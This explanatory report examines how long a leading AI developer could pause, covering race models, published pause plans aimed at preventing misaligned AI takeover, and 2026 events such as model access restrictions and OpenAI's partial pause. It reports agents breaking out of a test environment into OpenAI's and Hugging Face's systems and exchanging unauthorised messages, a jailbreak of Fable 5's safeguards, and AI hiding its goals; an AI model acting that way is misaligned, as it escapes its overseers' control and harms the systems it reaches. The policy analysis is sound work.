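In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity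 between teams. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its lead in capability over the second team. Suppose the leader chooses safety x. The second team can still win if it cuts its own safety to just below x − Δ, and that number is then also its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)x. It will cut corners whenever x − Δ is greater than (1 − e)x, which simplifies to x > Δ/e. The leader can therefore afford this much safety and no more:

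x = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.6, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.4, which is better for that team than the 0.3 it would expect from losing. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.25 raises the leader's safety level to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%.

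More teams make the race more dangerous in this case, because the second-best of many teams tends to be closer to the best. With μ and e both equal to 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead from a third to a sixth and raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance rises from 50% to 80%.

Adding teams can instead lower the chance of disaster when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks then, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak.

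Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams which know nothing about anyone's capability always take the fewest risks. Publishing estimates of the gap could therefore increase risk, since a leader that learns its rival is close has a reason to take more risks. But without such estimates, a leader could not tell how long it could safely pause.

The model leaves out most of what happens in a real race. Each team chooses its level of safety once, so no team can stop, watch its rivals and start again, and capability doesn't change over time. The model also assumes that safety only holds a team back in the race, although a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. The model supports the general claim that a longer lead lets a leader take more care, but it doesn't provide a way to convert a lead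 of six months into a value of Δ.

### A race in which the leader can wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that can each race, pause or go at any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm's capability. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that ends all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

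The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how risky a race would be:

| Risk of racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only a race |
| λ between the two limits | Either a race or joint pacing |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Joint pacing, but not a permanent race |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Between them, what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. In a worked example with λ at 0.9, the leader is at the safety threshold and has a small lead. If it expects the rival to always race, it races too. Holding back until the rival catches up would give it only a short safe period before it loses the lead, and its expected profit would be about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. If it expects the rival to slow down after catching up, it can wait at the threshold until the rival draws level, and both then advance only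 as fast as safety does.

The pause formula treats parity as the moment when the leader's restraint stops working, but in Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative case, joint restraint begins at parity, and the leader gives up its lead to get there. Whether giving up the lead is wise depends on what the follower will do next, which can't be learned by measuring the lag.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could also lead two countries to accept a moratorium. Its payoffs resemble those of Armstrong and colleagues in that a country that loses a safe race still gets most of the benefit unless the winner's advantage is large.

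Restraint is harder to sustain with several competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts. They take 18 months, compared with 69 months for labs under a common speed rule. If one lab adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only part of the way, and most of the possible reduction in risk is lost. In the model, if every lab published all its findings immediately, all of them would slow to the common pace because none could get ahead. Publishing weights months after training falls well short of that level of openness.

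None of these models is a forecast. Fudenberg and Koh include only two firms and no government, and they assume that spending on safety research doesn't affect how fast the safety threshold rises. Gan chose the size of the commercial prize and adjusted the strength of competition until the model reproduced an assumed racing speed.

Secrecy makes cooperation harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model too. If firms see each other's models only after a delay, a firm that breaks an understanding on pace can build a larger lead before the other responds. At moderate levels of risk, joint pacing works only if that delay is short enough. A rival that watched only public releases would have seen a model of Mythos Preview's class about three and a half months late.

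## What published plans would do with a lead of months or years

Several researchers and one leading lab have published plans for using a lead over other developers. Most of these authors worry about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend, and about takeover, in which misaligned systems permanently take control from people. They disagree about how long a lead the top labs can get and how much of the problem anyone could solve before it ran out.

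### Plans sorted by the lead they assume

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorted the options by how much political will each one needs. More political will means more time for safety work:

| Plan | Who acts | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
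| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little support | No set period, and limited computing power |

Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, the worst case, in which almost nobody makes an effort. He nevertheless concluded that people should work mainly on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

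In late 2026, American developers led Moonshot AI by three to five months, which would be enough for Plan C. No single company had that lead over all its rivals, since Anthropic's public models were at most three weeks ahead of OpenAI's and Google's. A company that wanted to follow Plan C would have needed a much stronger unreleased model, or rivals willing to stop at the same time. Plan B would be possible only if Chinese developers slowed down a lot once American ones stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would then need about a year to catch up, which is at the bottom of Plan B's range.

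### *AI 2040* and its alternatives

Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project that labels its plans with the same letters. It follows Plan A, which the group recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field) from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, summarises the steps. In 2029 the two governments make a deal that doesn't require them to trust each other. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country sends inspectors to the other, and all new training stops while existing models keep running. Within a year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power. Research restarts in 2030, but developers have to publish almost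 all of it, so dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. Capability gains stop again in 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field, and careful progress towards superintelligence resumes in 2040.

Plan A deliberately gives up the lead. It relies on inspection to keep anyone from racing ahead, and it calls for many developers at the frontier so that no company or government has a monopoly.

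Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the main alternatives, assuming that the United States attempts each one from early 2029. The third column gives the time from AI that automates coding to AI capable of a takeover:

| Plan | What happens | Years | Chance of avoiding takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China slow down under a verified deal | 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
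| B | The US sabotages Chinese projects and spends the extra lead on safety | 2–3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US regulates its own companies | 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | The labs race at nearly full speed | 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

These figures don't show how much a given amount of time improves safety. Moving from Plan D to Plan C raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 15 percentage points but adds only about five weeks, which can hardly explain the increase. A lab that chooses Plan C also has leaders who care about safety, while Plan D requires a lab to spend only 1% of its resources on safety. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, though he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

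The comparison is more explicit about how much safety work each plan allows. Lifland gives Plan D 200 researcher-years and the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for a year, and Plan A a million researcher-years and 100 billion chip-years. But he had to judge for himself how much work alignment requires.

The scenario also includes Plan S, an indefinite halt. The AI Futures Project conceded, in reply to a reader who wanted a harder stop, that Plan S might be better than Plan A. According to Hamamoto, the project still prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within a decade or so. Safety researchers would have had weaker AI to study in the meantime, so the race would restart with less progress on alignment.

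### How one company could use 1 to 12 months

Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, the lead author of *AI 2040*, also drafted a roadmap for a company following Plan C. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of their rough notes, they assume that a responsible company is ahead and that American or foreign rivals would need 1 to 12 months to overtake it.

Published plans would use most of a lead of months or years for a single late pause. The leading company would keep developing its AI until the AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and the work of making AI safe. The company would then stop raising general capability and use the pause to make the AI trustworthy enough to be given that work.

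A late pause could allow more safety research than an early one of the same length, because more capable AI would be available to do it. In the racing scenario in *AI 2040*, AI software research runs at 5 times today's speed once AI has automated coding, and at 25 times once AI outperforms human AI researchers. If safety research sped up equally, a three-month pause would allow 15 months of work at today's pace in the first stage and more than six years in the second.

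Greenblatt and Larsen warn that AI may be comparatively bad at conceptual research whose results are hard to check, so they don't assume an equal speed-up. They also expect that making AI smarter beyond a certain level would not speed up the work further, because people would need time to understand the results.

The company also has to keep part of its lead in reserve, because after it hands the work to its AI systems, they must develop safe successors while competitors are still catching up. For example, a company with a six-month lead might pause for four or five months and save the rest. With a much longer lead, it could also add an earlier pause.

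Poor security would also change the timing of a slowdown. If Chinese developers progress mainly by using leaked American models and methods, the leader loses almost nothing by slowing down early. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage on its own. In Gan's model, a follower never quite catches up with a leader moving at that speed.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect any of this to make AI safe. They call a takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of their plan, because the company would have too little time and would have to go ahead despite substantial risk. Greenblatt's own estimate is lower than that phrase suggests. Hamamoto gives the *AI 2040* authors' separate estimates of the chance of takeover if the leading lab spends part of its lead on safety:

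| Author | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|
| Greenblatt | About 20% |
| Halstead | About a third |
| Lifland and Dean | About 50% |
| Larsen and Kokotajlo | About 70% |

The six disagree mainly about how hard alignment is and how well a hurried company would handle it. Different information about the lead probably doesn't explain their 50-point spread, because they all worked on the same scenario. Lifland's own figures also vary, since his comparison of the plans implies a 60% chance of takeover under Plan C.

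### Slowing every American company by law

A government could slow all its companies at once, so that no domestic rival could overtake the leader in three weeks. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the United States to do this:

- Pause capability gains temporarily, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. That would leave 5% for improving capabilities.
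- Let companies use a model for AI research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- Limit the risk each company may take, as estimated by independent assessors, to something like a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month.

The group considers the risk limit the best option if the government does it well, because it would slow companies only when slowing reduces danger. But it is also the easiest option for companies to influence or for a government to abuse, because it depends on the assessors' opinions.

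To illustrate the benefit, the group supposes that going from automated coding to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance of takeover. A risk limit might cut the chance of takeover to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group stresses that these numbers are highly uncertain, and it doesn't derive the 35-point drop from the number of months gained.

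### Whether a few months are enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, thinks they probably aren't. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview in which he gave several reasons:

- A capable misaligned system could hide its goals until people could no longer stop it, so developers can't rely on testing and fixing faults as they appear.
- The path to superintelligence will probably include several new designs and many training runs. Developers may have to stop and redo some of them, and the delays add up.
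- Safety measures can take time in themselves, for example if a safer system needs a longer training run.

He expects the work to take more than a year and doubts that even a decade would be enough for human researchers alone. He finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed could finish it in a few years.

His reasons explain why the work could take a long time, but not how long it would take. He rejects three months mostly on the grounds that hard problems usually take longer. That is a reasonable judgement, but it gives no basis for choosing between one year and five.

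There is better evidence of what a lead makes possible in computer security. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month with access to Claude Mythos Preview than in all of 2025. Other AI developers took about five months to match that model's ability to build exploits, so defenders had time to fix many bugs. Developers can count the security bugs they fix, but they have no such count for hidden goals in an AI system. The Firefox result is therefore much better evidence for a pause of a few months to repair software than for one to solve alignment.

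### Making the lead longer first

Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028. In May 2026, it described the existing lead as at least several months. It proposes extending this lead by stopping chip smuggling, blocking Chinese companies' access to American chips in foreign data centres, tightening controls on chipmaking equipment and preventing distillation.

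The case for lengthening the lead first is that a longer lead makes it easier to be cautious. Anthropic argues that companies in a close race feel pressure to release models without careful safety checks, and that governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. With the lead it wants, a major new capability that American labs reached in 2028 would not reach China until 2029 or 2030.

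Anthropic also wants the lead because it fears that China's government would use the strongest AI for repression and military advantage, and because it wants democracies to set the rules. It doesn't set aside any of the 12 to 24 months for slowing down. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh's guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a version of Plan B that needs a lead of at least a year. The United States would spend the whole lead on alignment research.

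Anthropic's plan centers on chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said that access to chips is the most significant of the factors in the gap that governments can control. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study in which stronger controls give America about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

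Those figures support the claim that China is short of chips, but they don't show that more controls would produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. By Parrack's figure, the United States already has about nine times as much computing power as China, yet its labs are only months ahead. If the two ratios measure the same thing, an increase from nine to 11 would be modest. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs now make up for the shortage by distilling American models and evading the controls, so closing both routes would let American labs get the full benefit of their advantage in chips. The effect of closing them depends on how much distillation contributes, which is still disputed.

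If a lead came from cutting off distillation, each month of it would also allow a shorter pause than a month of today's lead. Chinese developers would start further behind, but they would already have learned to manage without distillation, so they wouldn't slow as much when the leaders stopped. A 12-month lead might then allow a pause of little more than 12 months.

Marsh is unsure whether a longer American lead makes an agreement with China more likely. China would have more reason to accept limits if it expected to lose a race. But the United States would have less reason to offer them, and each country might feel more threatened by the other. Even members of the AI Futures Project disagree about export controls. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter issue on the paper, argues more broadly that Anthropic treats its beliefs about the competition as settled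 and ignores evidence against them.

### Binding the followers with a deal

If alignment takes years, no lead now expected would be long enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing only American companies can gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. Marsh adds that a leader without an agreement has only bad options near the end: handing control to AI it doesn't fully trust, or sabotaging its rivals and risking a war.

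A deal between the two governments would need to work even if both tried to cheat, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the AI Futures Project would arrange this. Only a few companies design or make advanced chips, so the governments could control where new ones go. They would trace existing chips through sales records and large data centres, then move them to sites both countries can inspect. The group estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. Equipment to monitor what the chips do would take another one to two years to develop.

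The remaining 1.5% is one reason the group plans for a slowdown of roughly a decade instead of an indefinite one. It calculates that a secret project with so few chips would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives other reasons not to wait much longer than that. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and the main American and Russian arms treaties lasted a few decades. Training also takes less computing power every year, so a dangerous model may one day need only a few scattered machines that inspectors could not find.

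The length of this slowdown therefore depends on how long a deal could last, and only partly on how long alignment takes. Kokotajlo says the pause should continue if alignment is still unsolved, but the reasons to expect a deal to fail would still apply.

If the deal collapsed after several years, the world could be in a worse position than today. Followers would have caught up by design, so no country would have a lead to fall back on, and everyone would have more chips. As a remedy, *AI 2040* proposes that each country build its new data centres where its rival could easily reach them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. Each could then expect to lose that extra computing power if the deal broke down.

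Some readers of the announcement thought that controlling chips would not be enough. One argued that researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wanted to restrict what researchers may publish. A different reader replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, so controlling chips would slow that progress too.

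Plan A's most immediate weakness is that both governments have to agree to it. According to Hamamoto, the authors put the chance of Plan A happening at 3% to 15%. In the interview with Kokotajlo, the estimate is 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Even if Plan A happened, Kokotajlo would expect about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

### The case against slowing down

Some opponents of a pause, like House Speaker Mike Johnson, think the American lead is too valuable to give up. The lead may also be too short for a pause to help much, and Kokotajlo's view that a few months won't solve alignment supports that argument. If alignment takes years to solve and China won't agree to a deal, a short pause could use up the lead without solving it.

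The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. It adds that racing might not preserve the lead anyway, because American labs protect their models so poorly from theft.

But to speed up again in time, the leader has to know when the follower is close. If a Chinese lab kept a finished model private for three months, the Americans would have to restart at least three months before its public scores caught up, or accept losing the lead for a time. The leader can therefore safely pause for less time than the follower needs to catch up.

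Other opponents think the danger is remote. If superintelligence isn't coming soon, they argue, there is no reason to make large sacrifices to delay it. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls this the strongest and loudest objection to the plan. He names Joshua Saxe, who compared the warnings with earlier predictions about AI and radiologists that didn't come true. According to Hamamoto, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts the scenario's economics and finds it hard to take seriously a year in which the economy grows by 50%.

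Pethokoukis's objection weakens the scenario's forecasts of wealth more than its case for a slowdown, since AI could be dangerous without producing that much growth. The comparison with radiologists is also weak evidence about AI research, which Kokotajlo expects to be fully automated by the end of 2028. Neither objection applies to a short pause to deal with a danger that already exists. Defenders had good reason to want a few months with Mythos Preview before attackers had anything similar, whether or not superintelligence is near.

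### Who stops first

A company that pauses alone can help even if it never regains the lead. Greenblatt and Larsen consider whether a responsible leader should pause and let itself be overtaken. It could then put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever took the lead, and giving up its position would show governments that it took the danger seriously. They doubt that any chief executive would agree to this. They note that competitors might not use the results, but warn that a company could accept this argument against pausing because it is convenient.

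A company that slows down loses less ground to its competitors if they slow down too. The AI Futures Project suggests that once companies all trusted the same outside assessors, they could reduce risk together in small steps, each slowing a little further as long as the others did too. The group calls this very fragile, because a single company that stopped cooperating could restart the race.

Followers could also stop first, so that the leader can stop without losing its lead. If OpenAI and Google had already stopped in mid-November, Anthropic could have paused for the three to five months by which Moonshot AI trailed it, instead of about three weeks. OpenAI and Google would have given up their chance of overtaking Anthropic, which was already ahead.

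Followers that stopped first would have had no guarantee that Anthropic would then stop, and Moonshot AI would have been catching up with them while they waited. A promise to stop for a few weeks, and to extend the pause only if the leader joined, would limit that risk. The companies would also need a way to check one another's training, because a follower that had stopped would look from outside much like one that was between releases.

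## What labs and governments have done with a lead

No leading lab has yet stopped all its capability work for months, so nobody has tested how long a paused leader would stay ahead. Labs and the US government have taken the smaller step of keeping some models from the public, and OpenAI has paused part of its training. Holding back a release gives defenders time before attackers can use the model, but only a halt in development slows the leader, because a lab that holds back one model can keep building the next.

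### The six-month pause proposed in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter proposed that labs and outside experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, and that governments impose a moratorium if the labs refused, but no lab agreed to pause.

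In hindsight, OpenAI could have paused alone for six months and kept first place. A pause that began with the letter would have ended in September 2023, more than two months before Google announced Gemini Ultra, the first rival model with a serious claim to match GPT-4. That announcement came almost nine months after GPT-4's release, and the public could use Gemini Ultra two months later. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus followed nearly 12 months after GPT-4, and comparable open-weight models followed after 13 to 16 months.

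OpenAI did something similar to the proposed pause without agreeing to it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and rivals caught up over the following year. The proposed pause would also have let them catch up, because it allowed labs to train models up to GPT-4's level.

Nobody could have known in March 2023 how long GPT-4's lead would last. A lab that tried the same thing alone in late 2026 would probably have only weeks before a rival overtook it.

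### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the protections each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason. The company argues that catastrophic risk depends on what all developers do, and that a responsible developer that fell behind would lose the ability to do safety research. It concedes that this had not yet happened. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

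Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post on the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests didn't prove that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the evidence grew, but they had moved slowly.

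Some of the protections may also have been impossible to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and judged it currently impossible to meet. If Anthropic had required something like that standard and kept its old promise, it could have faced an indefinite pause with a lead of only weeks. It could have technically kept the promise by choosing easier standards, but it thought that would defeat the policy's purpose.

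Under its new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases, depending on what competitors do. The promise applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The delay ends if "we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

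Anthropic will also delay if every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. That delay will last until Anthropic's precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak precautions, the situation Anthropic cited as its reason for changing the policy.

The first promise is also hard to trigger, because Anthropic would need clear evidence about models its rivals haven't released. It can't see those models, and its rivals are close behind. The July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix containing these promises.

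### Keeping Claude Mythos Preview from the public

On 7 April 2026, six weeks after changing its policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company instead gave access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits.

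Britain's AISI defines "preparation time" as the period between when defenders can use the strongest closed model and when others can get the same hacking ability without the same safeguards. An open-weight model of equal ability therefore ends this period, but a rival's closed model doesn't if its safeguards hold.

Anthropic's partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In its *Project Glasswing* update of 22 May, the company reported that they had found more than 10,000 serious ones. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

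Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects, and Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 1,094 as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company's public tally for flaws of every severity, which Openwall (2026) reproduced, showed 1,596 reports and 97 known fixes.

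These early figures understate how many flaws maintainers eventually fixed. Software makers customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and they release some fixes without an announcement. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, but some maintainers had so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down. The time defenders need therefore depends more on human labour than on how well the model finds flaws.

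It is also unclear how much the restricted model, Mythos Preview, contributed to finding flaws. According to Epoch AI, 21 large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners.

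Publicly available models helped with repairs too. Companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they didn't have to wait for volunteers. So some of the preparation could have happened without an exclusive head start, if someone had paid for it.

### How quickly the defenders' lead ran out

Mythos Preview's exclusivity was already in doubt after 16 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. In AISI's simulated attack on a company, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected.

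That comparison made the two models look closer than they were. Epoch AI found that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that others were too easy to show a difference between the models. Once harder tests were available, Epoch estimated that the version given to partners was about seven months ahead of the trend in building exploits (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months). The central estimates put Mythos Preview ahead of GPT-5.5 by roughly four months of ordinary progress.

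The answer to how long defenders had depends on which later model counts as comparable:

| Model | Available in 2026 | Time since 7 April | Comparison with Mythos Preview | Obstacles to misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 16 days | Close on some tests, weaker at exploits | Closed, with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 weeks | Same class | Closed, with stronger safeguards |
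| Kimi K3 | July | 14 weeks | Much weaker, but completed one simulated attack | Few |
| GLM-5.3 | September | About 5 months | Builds complete exploits | Users can remove them |

GLM-5.3 ended the window for building exploits, as AISI defines it, after about five months, though it still trailed Mythos Preview in hacking overall. About three of those months remained when Fable 5, a model of the same class, became widely available. The remaining time helped only as long as Fable 5's safeguards kept attackers from using it to hack.

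Many defenders had less than five months. Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare technology, on 2 June, eight weeks after the launch. That was a week before Fable 5 came out and about three months before GLM-5.3. A flaw found on 22 May could stay private until 20 August under the 90-day disclosure custom, leaving users only a few weeks to install the fix before an open-weight model could build complete exploits.

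Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have models of Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai matched one of Mythos Preview's most dangerous skills only three months later. Developers may reach such skills without aiming for them. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of better programming and autonomy.

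The restriction did not slow Anthropic's own development. The company released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May. It doubled the number of people working on safeguards in the month before Fable 5's launch. Still, it wrote on 2 June that no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release. It made a general release a week later. In October it replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals.

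### The government's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government applied export controls to it and to Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected partners could use. The order barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. After the government agreed on 26 June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

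According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was prompted by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic used the time to train a new filter, which blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases but also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

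The withdrawal probably did little to keep this ability from attackers. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code. One of the tested models was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The order did not cover it, so if Anthropic's results are right, people could still get the ability from that model. However, Anthropic had an interest in showing that the leak was harmless.

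For several weeks, American restrictions also limited the newest models of the two leading American labs but left Chinese and other foreign developers free to continue. The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to DW. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days into the withdrawal.

The order restricted access to finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. It may still have slowed some research, because it also covered Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals, according to DW. It probably hindered followers a little too, because they could not collect Fable 5's answers for distillation while nobody outside Anthropic could use the model.

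### OpenAI's partial pause

OpenAI is the only leading lab in these episodes that stopped some of its development. In July, agents running on its models broke out of a test environment while trying to solve hacking exercises. They got into OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's security team noticed on 19 July, and the company made its role public two days later.

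OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced this on 18 August and said the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

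The company had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company's safety framework defines as critical. It had to isolate its most dangerous experiments from the internet and the rest of its systems before continuing them. It moved safety and alignment work to the secure systems first.

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff should now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is a useful result for a short pause, although OpenAI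 tested the monitoring on an incident it already understood.

Monitoring could eventually delay progress more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. If the supply of chips is fixed, the monitored work has about a sixth less computing power for as long as monitoring is required.

Two weeks was too short to much affect OpenAI's place among the leaders. OpenAI had been gaining about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index, so even a complete two-week stop would have set it back only about half a point. GPT-6 Astra still took the lead among publicly released models when it came out in early September. Less than a week later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems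 in mathematics.

OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that had made OpenAI pause. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI was therefore able to pause briefly without Anthropic's agreement. Holding back OpenAI's largest run could have hurt the company more. The run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour before resuming it, but did not say how much would be enough.

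The incident also shows how late a pause can start. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. The people who dealt with a related outage in early July didn't realise what the messages meant, and OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. A lab that plans to stop at the first sign of danger needs someone who can recognise the sign and has the authority to stop the work. OpenAI has since said it is writing clearer rules on both.

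### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop the tools needed to set the pace of that research deliberately, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

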